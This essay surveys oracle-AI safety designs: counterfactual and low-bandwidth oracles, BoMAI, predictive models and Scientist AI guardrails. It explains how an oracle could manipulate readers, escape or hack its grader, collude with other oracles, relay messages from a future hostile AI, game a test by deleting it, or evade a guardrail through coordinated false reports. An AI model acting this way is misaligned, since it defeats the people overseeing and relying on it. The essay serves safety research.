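In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats capability control, which limits what an AI can do, as a supplement to motivational control, which shapes what it wants. He thinks capability control is at best a temporary help, because without motivational control the owners would have to keep a superintelligence locked up forever. A box alone would have to withstand every escape attempt. If the AI has no reason to leave, it makes no attempts, and the box is a safeguard in case the builders got its goals wrong.

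According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's chapter on oracles considers both kinds of control. He thinks an oracle might be useful even if its goals differ from its owners', especially if they can check its answers. But he also sees danger in creating any powerful agent whose goals don't match ours, even if those goals are tame.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible output would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. A clever enough oracle would print that output. If the owners always switched it off before reading its answer, it would have nothing to gain from manipulating them, but it would also have no reason to write anything useful.

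Their solution is the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only on rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the cancer researcher wants to know how much a new drug will shrink tumours in a group of mice:

1. The oracle writes a forecast, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random device decides whether to erase it. Let the chance of erasure be 1 per cent.
3. If the device spares the forecast, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the researcher read it.
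4. If the device erases the forecast, no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the experiment to finish, and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the forecast was.

Let F be the true result, *o* the oracle's forecast and S(F, o) the score for accuracy. I_E equals 1 if the device erases the forecast and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Suppose that an honest forecast scores 0.9 whether or not anyone reads it. A manipulative forecast scores 1.0 if people read it, because it gets them to make it come true, and 0.2 if they don't. The oracle has to choose before the device does, so its expected reward depends on which answers count:

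| Answers that earn a reward | Honest forecast | Manipulative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.900 | 0.992 |
| Only answers that people read | 0.891 | 0.990 |
| Only erased answers | 0.009 | 0.002 |

An honest answer does best only in the last row. An answer certain to get the oracle released would also earn nothing there, because people can release the oracle only if they read the answer. Armstrong's earlier erasure device made an oracle indifferent to its readers but gave it no reason to answer well. The occasions when the answer is erased now give it that reason.

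The exact chance of erasure doesn't affect the oracle's choice, because it multiplies both numbers in the last row equally. But at 1 per cent, the owners get only one graded answer for every 100 questions, so training is slow. At 10 per cent, the oracle learns ten times as fast, but the owners lose a tenth of its answers.

The oracle must also get its highest average score by reporting the true expected value. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore use a proper scoring rule, which has this property. A common example is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. If a company has a 70 per cent chance of earning 10 and a 30 per cent chance of earning nothing, its expected profit is 7. A forecast of 7 has an average squared error of 21, while a forecast of 5 has 25 and a forecast of 10 has 30. Under such a rule, the oracle reports E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

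The outcome can differ a lot depending on whether people read the oracle's forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the device erases a forecast, each company's profit is a fixed number between 0 and 25. When investors see the forecast, the profit becomes 70 per cent of that number plus 60 per cent of the forecast. So a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6 and investors see it.

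The network learned only from the erased rounds, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because the real profit was always 30 per cent higher than the network had learned to predict. An oracle graded on published forecasts could have been exactly right about the same company by forecasting 10.5, because that forecast would have caused a profit of 10.5. The experiment shows that the reward formula works as intended, but it is not evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because a network with one layer of 128 neurons cannot scheme.

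The design works only for questions whose answers will become known without the oracle's help. The researcher has to run her mouse experiment even when the forecast is erased before she sees it. After an erasure, she also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a list that its owners have judged safe. The owners might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. The oracle would still have an incentive to escape, but no answer on the list would let it do so.

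People read these answers and then reward the oracle for how they turn out. If the list contains the names of companies and the question is whose shares will do best this week, the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the one the oracle named. With 11 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the sixth earns 0.5 and naming the worst earns 0.

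The reward has to arrive within a single episode, which here means one question and the week that follows it. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many weeks could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. This requirement is the main addition to the short answers that Armstrong recommended in 2012.

The same problem limits how far owners can lengthen the list. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both get their reward when the message works.

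A low-bandwidth oracle also accounts for people reading its answer, so it may name a share that will rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, meaning that the best answer is the same as if the oracle had said nothing.

### The contest for good questions

Both designs limit what people can ask. In *Contest*, a 2019 forum post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. His own example was choosing among a million AI safety projects. A low-bandwidth oracle names one team. The owners fund that team and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice has done better after a year. Naming one project in a million takes 20 bits. A counterfactual oracle could give similar advice if its owners commit to funding two random teams whenever the device erases its answer.

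*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, from June 2020, awards the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates. The best suggestions used the oracle to predict what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. Dai proposed asking for the best posts that a research forum would publish in some future period. When the oracle's answer was erased, an automatic system would wait for the real posts and score how closely the oracle's versions matched them.

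This could save a lot of time, but the results would be no better than what people would have produced. Training could also be slow, because a forecast of next year's research takes a year to grade. Dai saw another problem with asking for future news to prevent disasters. A disaster bad enough to destroy the grading system would never appear in the oracle's training, so a reassuring forecast might be very weak evidence that no such disaster is coming.

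Dai and a participant called William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. Dai's oracle would name the place on Earth where investigators should look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress, and they would reward it according to what they found. Dai called this a way to run a "minimally intrusive police state". Dividing the Earth's land into ten-metre squares gives about 1.5 trillion locations, so each answer carries about 40 bits, as much information as 26 of Armstrong's three-way replies. William_S's oracle would help people criticise a plan for building safe AI. They would list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle would pick one. They would then spend equal time on its choice and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

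| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How much will this drug shrink tumours in mice? | Yes, if the laboratory also runs the experiment after an erasure | Only as a choice among a few ranges |
| Which of these 50 drugs works best? | Yes, if the laboratory tests all 50 after an erasure | Yes, if the laboratory compares the choice with others |
| Can you design a new drug? | Only by predicting what chemists would design | No, unless the design is already on the list |
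| How can we end this war? | Only by predicting what advisers would suggest | Only by choosing among existing plans |

### Messages from a later AI

One of the smaller prizes, $150, went to a pseudonymous participant, cousin_it, for finding a flaw in the counterfactual oracle. He had suggested that people commit to writing, a week after any erasure, a message to their past selves containing whatever they would most like to have known. The oracle would predict that message. If an Unfriendly AI took over during that week, it would write the message instead, and the oracle, by predicting accurately, would deliver the AI's words to people who could still have stopped it.

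Overlapping forecasts make this worse. If people ask a new oracle every few days, this week's oracle predicts a message that people would write after reading next week's message, and so on. An AI that appears years from now might pass instructions back along the chain. To do so, it would have to care about a world in which the erasure never happened, as Dai pointed out, and spend resources in its own world to influence that other world.

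Long chains also require very accurate oracles. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of passing on a working message, a chain of 52 weekly links succeeds about 0.4 per cent of the time. An AI could repeat itself to make errors less harmful.

Another participant suggested a remedy that cousin_it called a big improvement. After an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has an answer erased, everyone would stop using oracles for *N* days. Insurance against erasures could compensate customers for the interruption. The pause breaks the chain, but an AI that arises within the first *N* days could still send a message back one step.

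Low-bandwidth oracles can have a milder form of the problem. If an Unfriendly AI is about to arise and would give the oracle the highest possible score, the oracle has a reason to recommend against any action that would stop that AI.

### Oracles that cooperate

Two counterfactual oracles might also help each other deliberately. Suppose that A and B each have a 1 per cent chance of erasure, independently of each other. Each can give an honest answer or one that contains the design of a dangerous AI. If people read A's dangerous answer and build the AI, the AI can take control of whatever B is forecasting and make B's own dangerous answer correct. It doesn't need to let B out. B earns a reward only when the device erases its answer, and on 99 per cent of those occasions people read A's. Assuming that an honest forecast then scores zero, B's average scores on its erased occasions are:

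| B's answer | A is honest | A is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous | 0.20 | 0.99 |

B does best by matching A, whether A answers honestly or gives the dangerous answer. Both oracles score higher when they cooperate against people than when they are both honest. They can cooperate without communicating if each can predict how the other reasons.

Armstrong's first thought was to build oracles that consider only the effects of their own answers. Two of these would not strike such a deal, because A's answer has no effect on the occasions when A can earn a reward. But an owner can't control how other people build their oracles. If B commits to giving the dangerous answer and A can predict this, A's best response is to give the dangerous answer too.

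He then proposed an oracle that refuses all deals. It first assumes that it will give some harmless default answer, such as a blank page, and works out how the other oracle would respond. It then treats that response as fixed and chooses its own best answer. In the table, B gains nothing from the dangerous answer if A prints a blank page, so B will be honest. A's best response to an honest B is to be honest too.

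This works in the example, but B could try to defeat it by pretending that it will give the dangerous answer whatever A does, and A would have to see through the pretence. Armstrong also admitted that the rule is a bad way for an agent to make decisions in general, and that an oracle using it would try to build successors that don't use it. The oracle must also be sure which machine it is. A critic pointed out that a distant superintelligence could run simulations of the oracle with the same inputs, so telling the oracle to assume that it is in a particular box may not be enough.

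Low-bandwidth oracles need a different precaution because they earn rewards in the world where people read their answers. If one oracle sees another's answer before giving its own, they can assemble a dangerous message piece by piece, even if each considers only what its own answer causes. Armstrong thought such oracles would be safe if they answered simultaneously, unless they also reasoned about what similar machines would do.

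### Keeping the grading honest

The counterfactual oracle is close to ordinary machine learning. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) compares it with supervised learning, in which a program makes guesses and a simple calculation measures how far each one is from a known correct answer. Nobody needs to read the guesses during training, so nobody can act on them and make them come true. The counterfactual oracle also keeps learning after its owners start to use it, and any question they ask it may turn out to be a training example.

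In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano recommends waiting until the system has acted before deciding whether to grade a case. Armstrong had given similar advice about spot checks on an oracle's answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe their designs as "both safe and useful", which Dai considered wrong or misleading because several dangers remain. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner pointed out that the grading system is a physical machine, so an oracle could earn a perfect score by hacking it. He thought that making the system very hard to hack would lead back to the problems of boxing. Dai replied that storing the answer in memory and measuring its distance from the correct one would leave much less to attack than letting people read the answer. That seems right, but the design still relies on a box for the grader, which must withstand the same superintelligence.

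Other people's oracles can also interfere with the grading. Suppose ten banks each run a counterfactual oracle to forecast the stock market, and each has its own random device. When one bank's device erases a forecast, at least one of the other nine banks' forecasts will almost certainly be public and may move the market. The oracles would then learn from each other's influence, as one commenter on Dai's post warned, and could make the manipulative forecasts that the design was meant to prevent. The banks could avoid this if they all agreed to share one random device.

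### Getting the reward into the machine

All these arguments assume that the oracle tries to maximize the reward its builders chose. In the comments on the contest, Christiano objected that even if a system seeking that reward would have no reason to manipulate anyone, the builders still need to know what kind of system their training will produce. A network that optimizes for accuracy only on erased answers might score as well throughout training as one that optimizes for accuracy on every answer.

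Grading an oracle one episode at a time doesn't guarantee that it will optimize for only the current episode. A commenter called Ofer described a learning method that scrambles the network completely whenever it fails at its task and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current episode, but after a very long run, the surviving network will probably be one that succeeds in every later episode, possibly because its actions make those episodes easier.

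Christiano answered that most methods in common use have no such effect, because they optimize the reward within each episode. Ofer later agreed that his argument probably didn't apply to them, though he thought it might apply to methods that imitate evolution. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, still worried that a network that plans ahead within an episode might naturally keep planning past the end of it, even if the training never rewarded that.

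*Underspecification of Oracle AI* separates several properties that builders would have to get right. An oracle may predict what would happen without its answer, or it may ignore the answer's consequences. It may aim to get one prediction right or many, and it may or may not consider how similar machines reason. If it is trained on past events that its predictions could not affect, the builders can learn little from its score alone about which kind they have produced.

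### A sealed room with a person inside

Erasing answers makes it hard to grade anything people have to judge for themselves, such as a research proposal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, in which a person reads and grades every answer but is locked in with the machine.

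BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with its operator. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for every remaining step is zero. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the total reward for the current episode.

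Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step and connect it to a data centre. BoMAI then loses any reward it would have earned in the other six steps. The data centre can't make up for this, because BoMAI's rewards for the episode are final before the operator can get there. The computer-collecting agent described earlier misled its reader because it valued computers outside the box, but nothing outside the room can improve BoMAI's score.

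BoMAI also has to believe this, and it starts out knowing nothing about the world. Cohen and colleagues noticed that it might conclude from experience that its reward is whatever number is in a certain memory cell, and not what the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both theories fit the evidence perfectly. But an AI that accepted the memory-cell theory might trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the number.

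To avoid this, they make BoMAI favor theories that need little memory to calculate what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a theory that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. A theory in which only the room matters can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward also has to track those events, which should take more memory.

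### What the theorem assumes

The safety theorem says that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. This depends on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. This makes the exact design impossible to run, because BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.
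- Every sufficiently accurate theory that would make BoMAI ambitious needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room really does keep information in.

The assumption about memory is the most open to doubt. Cohen and colleagues support it with data on programs that learn to play games. Among those that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the game's environment. This is consistent with the assumption but falls far short of establishing it for every accurate theory of a room with a human in it, as their argument requires.

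The theorem's guarantee also holds only eventually. It sets no bound on how many episodes must pass before BoMAI is safe, and BoMAI might act on a dangerous theory before then. In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said he suspected that BoMAI would be unambitious for its entire lifetime, but acknowledged that he had proved this only in the limit.

In the same discussion, Christiano argued that the theorem established less than Cohen was aiming for, and that many theories similar to the memory-cell one could cause trouble before the limit. He also thought BoMAI would probably rely for a time on theories containing simulated beings with harmful aims of their own. Cohen put the chance of this at about one in five, which he considered very high. Christiano was objecting to an earlier version of the design. Cohen and his colleagues later replaced the rule that gives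 each theory its starting weight, but the new proof also covers only the limit.

BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, according to a separate theorem. The mentor takes over for some whole episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching, but the probability of mentor-controlled episodes falls towards zero. The authors expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but they don't prove it.

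### Answers that please the operator

Even if BoMAI has no incentive to affect the world outside the room, it has a strong incentive to influence the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it will try to give convincing answers, and that these will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correct ones.

In Dai's medical example, the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator leaves and BoMAI gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so it says no. Cohen replied that BoMAI is suited only to tasks that an operator can grade without leaving the room.

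He thought people could correct deception by trial and error, because the deception would not be catastrophic. If a proposal failed, the operators would learn something and could ask in the next episode for the strongest argument against the new proposal. Dai pointed out that this argument would also be an attempt to persuade, so the operators would need a counterargument to it, and then another to that. Cohen suggested instead having two copies of the AI argue against each other, with one winning whatever reward the other loses.

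Dai was more concerned that an AI working for high rewards might convince its operator of a false but inspiring view of the world, which the operator might then spread after leaving the room. Cohen thought this unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since BoMAI would gain nothing from the idea's spread and would not optimize for it. That is a good reason to expect less harm than from an AI that optimized for gaining followers, but it is less reassuring if owners keep adjusting a machine that has already manipulated someone. If each adjustment led to a new form of manipulation with a 10 per cent chance of doing lasting damage, ten adjustments would carry a 65 per cent chance of it. Cohen suggested adding a second operator who would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and whose only power would be to end the episode.

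Christiano also doubted that BoMAI would be competitive. He thought people whose AI advisers only sounded good would quickly fall behind rivals with freer, more useful AIs. He questioned how efficiently BoMAI would use its computing power, because it considers every possible sequence of actions. An episode with 100 bits of output has about 10^30 possible sequences, and Christiano bet that a group of 10^30 humans would be smarter. Cohen expected practical versions to use a search that needed less computation, and said researchers would have to check whether each shortcut invalidated the safety argument.

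## 2019 to 2026: predictors without goals, and models connected to the world

While Armstrong, Cohen and their colleagues were designing oracles on paper, AI companies were building language models that answered questions in ordinary language. Nobody had written a utility function for these models, which begin as programs that predict text. At first, people used them much as the early writers had pictured using an oracle, by typing in a question and reading the answer.

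### What a language model learns to do

During pre-training, the first stage of its development, a language model goes through an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word from the words before it. It gives every possible word a probability *p*, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log *p* for the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a proper scoring rule, like those for counterfactual oracles, so the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives each word its true probability.

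During pre-training, a model guesses the next word of text that somebody has already written, so its guesses cannot change that word. Of the three kinds of machine that people have called oracles, a pre-trained model is closest to the calculator, and it also resembles the forecaster that Legg defended in 2008.

The complication is that people write text, and people have goals. A model that is good at predicting the next line of a blackmailer's letter will produce a threat, although it has nothing to gain from the blackmail. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even if it only imitated ordinary human self-preservation. (Cohen is the designer of BoMAI.)

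A low penalty in training also doesn't show how a model makes its guesses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a powerful language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator that picks a person to imitate, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

After pre-training, companies train the model further, rewarding it for answers that human raters like and for completing tasks such as repairing a computer program. Training on tasks selects actions by their results, whereas pre-training selects guesses by how well they match existing text. If a model earns a point whenever a broken program passes its tests, it can earn that point either by fixing the program or by deleting the test that fails.

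Bengio and colleagues write that a pre-trained model is not goal-directed, and that this later training typically makes it so. They add that people can use even a pre-trained model to pursue a goal by putting the goal in the prompt, asking what somebody with that goal would do next, and carrying out the answer. Tallinn's "master" program would have used Karnofsky's tool in the same way.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

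A predictor can influence the world even if nobody has given it a goal. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone makes it. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote about this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story from October 2019 that comes first on LessWrong's list of posts about oracle AI.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a run on a bank. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a run, and the chance of a run becomes 10 per cent if the forecast is 10 per cent, and 95 per cent if the forecast is 95 per cent. Either forecast would then be accurate.

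The two forecasts do not score equally well, however. When the forecast *p* is also the true chance, the expected squared error is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

- Forecast of 10 per cent: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- Forecast of 95 per cent: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

The forecast that ruins the bank has about half the error of the other, because a nearly certain disaster is easier to predict than a fairly unlikely one. The difference matters only if the AI's training method favours the forecast with the lower error.

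Some methods do push the AI towards forecasting 95 per cent. One is to score published forecasts against what happens next and adjust the AI to reduce its error. Another is to publish forecasts from ten versions of the AI and keep the version with the best record. None of the ten needs to want a bank run, since the developers do the selecting without realising it.

Training on old data doesn't favour either forecast. Hubinger and colleagues note that a language model's own predictions have never influenced its training data, so it gains nothing in training by considering their effects. But the data also contains no cases where its prediction should have influenced events and did not, so it gains nothing by ignoring those effects. Its forecast about the bank therefore depends on how it generalises, which people can't tell from its score. A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice, since it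 forecasts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

### When the best score goes to a false forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues studied a more detailed version of the bank. In their example, a published forecast of *p* makes the true chance of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all make themselves true. Mathematicians call these fixed points, and as long as the true chance changes smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one. But none of the three gets the best score:

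| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that chose its forecast to minimize this error would announce that a run was certain. The announcement would be false, but it would make a run so likely that the error would be small. The scoring rule was supposed to reward honesty, but in this case it rewards manipulation and exaggeration.

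Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is false, even if only one accurate forecast exists. They also simulated 948 situations, each with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast's average error was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules are impractical because they must penalise errors at some probabilities vastly more than equal errors at others. When more than one forecast would turn out accurate, the rules also favour either the lowest or the highest. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy.

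Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating events. Chan's model allows for audits, such as examining a bank's documents to check whether it misreported a figure, and includes a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation.

A better remedy may be to change the training instead of the score. Suppose the newspaper retrains its AI every month to match the chance of a run that followed last month's forecast, treating that forecast as fixed. If the first forecast is 20 per cent, the true chance is 15.8 per cent, which becomes the next forecast. The one after that is 12.9 per cent, and the forecasts gradually settle at 10 per cent. If the first forecast is 70 per cent, they climb to 90 per cent. The AI ends up accurate in either case, and its starting point determines which forecast it settles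 on, so the training does not favour a bank run for being easy to predict.

That removes the incentive to manipulate, but an AI that happens to start above 60 per cent will still help to ruin the bank month after month.

### A plan for using language models as predictors

In early 2023, when people still used most language models by typing in a prompt, Hubinger and colleagues described how someone might use a very powerful one as an oracle. They compared the model to a machine that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. A prompt describes what the camera has already shown, and the model predicts what comes next.

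Someone could use this to get research done by giving the model the first page of a research project and asking for a page dated a year later. To predict the later page, the model would have to work out what the researcher had discovered in between.

The user controls only what the camera shows, and the model infers the rest. One example is about Hubinger himself. A model that has little information about him except that he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area may infer that he has gone home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with more information might infer that there has been an earthquake.

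This becomes dangerous when someone asks for a text that no human could write. If a user asks for a complete solution to making AI safe, the most likely author may be a superintelligent AI, which may be hostile. A predictor without goals would then output what a hostile AI would write, as cousin_it had feared with counterfactual oracles. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that people could safely ask for at most what some conceivable group of humans could produce, and they knew of no way to make prompts safe beyond that limit.

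They also took self-fulfilling forecasts seriously. A model that favours predictable futures might steer towards bad ones because, as they note, live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. People would refuse to bring about a future that looked terrible, but their refusal would only favour forecasts that look good to their readers. As a remedy, they preferred prompting the model to predict a world without powerful AIs.

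Hubinger and colleagues still thought that careful prompting was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They were unsure whether the approach would apply to models further trained on human feedback. Since then, companies have trained their models much more heavily to complete tasks, so the approach now suits a model in its first stage of development better than the finished product.

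### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a machine that never acquires goals. The paper calls it Scientist AI and likens it to the oracles of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Its "world model" generates theories that could explain the available data, and its "inference machine" uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

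Suppose the cancer researcher asks whether a second drug will work on the resistant tumour. The world model produces two theories and gives each a probability, which is higher for theories that are short and fit the data well:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that the second drug works if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The cells pump the first drug out | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The first drug's target has changed shape | 0.3 | 0.2 |

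The inference machine averages over both:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

A machine that relied only on the theory it rated most probable would have answered 90 per cent. Averaging the theories' predictions keeps the machine from being overconfident, and the researcher can ask to see the theories used to calculate the answer.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI is dangerous in the way they fear only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence. Its only action is to give a probability, and because there is one correct probability for each question, it has no room to choose among answers for their effects. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry out a plan over several of them. (Armstrong recommended resetting an oracle for much the same reason.)

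A trained machine will only approximate the correct probability, so other factors could influence its estimate. For example, a theory in the world model might contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and every ten extra bits of length divide its starting probability by 1,024. This is reassuring if the most accurate theories contain nothing like a scheming agent. Christiano had doubted that this was true of BoMAI, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the danger needs more research.

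They expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates how likely the action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and it recommends combining the predictor with independent checks and operational controls. The oracle then checks the actions of a machine that is free to act, and to do this well it has to be at least as capable as that machine.

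### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast Scientist AI with earlier boxing proposals, which they describe as aiming to contain a finished superintelligence. They want to train the AI "within the box" so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their method has two main requirements for training.

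The training data for Scientist AI would be rewritten to record who made a claim and when. If a blogger writes that a drug is safe, the data records that the blogger wrote this on a certain date. Whether the drug is safe is a separate statement, and the machine has to estimate its probability. An ordinary language model might answer a question about the drug with what a blogger would probably write, while Scientist AI is supposed to treat the blogger's claim as evidence, which may be weak. Bengio and colleagues set out what a system for rewriting the data must achieve, but they do not provide a finished one.

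They also require that training never reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor can learn only from a fixed set of data. If the newspaper's forecasts lead to a bank run, the developers may include the run in the data for a later version, but they may not use it to decide which current version to keep. This rules out the contest described above between ten versions of the AI.

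When two forecasts would each make themselves true, separate, ordinary code chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect. For the bank, the rule could prefer the less harmful forecast, so the newspaper would publish 10 per cent. Somebody has to write down which outcome is less harmful, which is easy for a bank run but harder for an election, but people at least know that they are making the choice.

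The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

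If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

The inequality is almost trivial, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues think R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to get past its guardrail, usually by underestimating harm many times in a coordinated way. If a harmful plan needs 20 false reports that a step is safe, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the chance that all 20 occur is 1 in 10^40.

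That calculation treats the errors as independent, and in a neural network they may not be. If one flaw in the network causes all 20 errors, the plan succeeds as often as the flaw occurs. In the formula, C accounts for training that makes such a flaw more common. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards the predictor for causing harm. This is plausible, but nobody has estimated C and R for a real system. Until somebody does, the theorem gives a reason to try the method but doesn't justify trusting a particular machine.

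They acknowledge that a network could contain a process it never puts into words. They reply that such a process would have to either show up in the machine's explanations or produce the coordinated errors they consider rare. Their guarantee doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions among several such predictors.

### An honest oracle with the wrong reader

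Misuse could be a serious problem even if the theorem's assumptions hold. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked whether an oracle could help people defend themselves without also helping would-be attackers. They tried a small version of the question on Claude Opus 5.5, a current language model from Anthropic. It refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to be the likely victim and wanted to prepare, it listed strategies a coworker might use.

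Their main result is about a contest in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Neither side can work out its best strategy unaided, and the oracle cannot tell them apart, so both receive the same advice. The proof is roughly this:

1. Suppose that the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. The attacker has the same advice and at least as much computing ability, so he can work out her best strategy too.
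3. In almost all such contests, finding one side's best strategy becomes much easier once the other side's is known.
4. The attacker can therefore work out his own best strategy as well.

So an oracle that gives the defender all the help she needs in every contest cannot hold anything back from the attacker in any of them. The proof does not depend on the oracle's goals, so it applies to a perfect Scientist AI as much as to any other system whose advice is public.

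In a simpler example, treasure is hidden in one of two places. Each side searches one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each expects half. If the oracle tells only the defender where to look, she expects three quarters. If it tells both, each expects half again, so the advice helps neither.

The result is less bleak than the paper's title suggests. In another example, the oracle raises the defender's share from a half to three quarters by publishing some of what it knows and keeping the rest secret. Owners can also check who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues say developers already do this to some extent by first releasing their most advanced models only to approved users. Wilson and Bostrom agreed in 2005 that access to an oracle would need limits.

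Mattsson and colleagues also question whether anyone could build a Scientist AI that stayed an oracle. They ask why such a capable machine would not act directly in the world or try to change its confinement. That is a good question about a boxed agent, but it depends on the machine having some reason to act, which Bengio's training method is meant to avoid giving it. They do not examine that method, so their theorem is a stronger criticism of how people might use Scientist AI than of its design.

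### What became of the box

Most developers have moved away from the oracle design. By early 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents that plan and act for themselves. Their models now search the web, write and run programs, and operate other software. As expected from the competition argument, an agent that can do this is worth more to customers than a system that gives advice and waits for a person to carry it out.

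An AI without a body could still do a great deal through an internet connection. Bengio and colleagues point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, and that hackers do great damage using only an internet connection. An AI could also pay people to do physical tasks.

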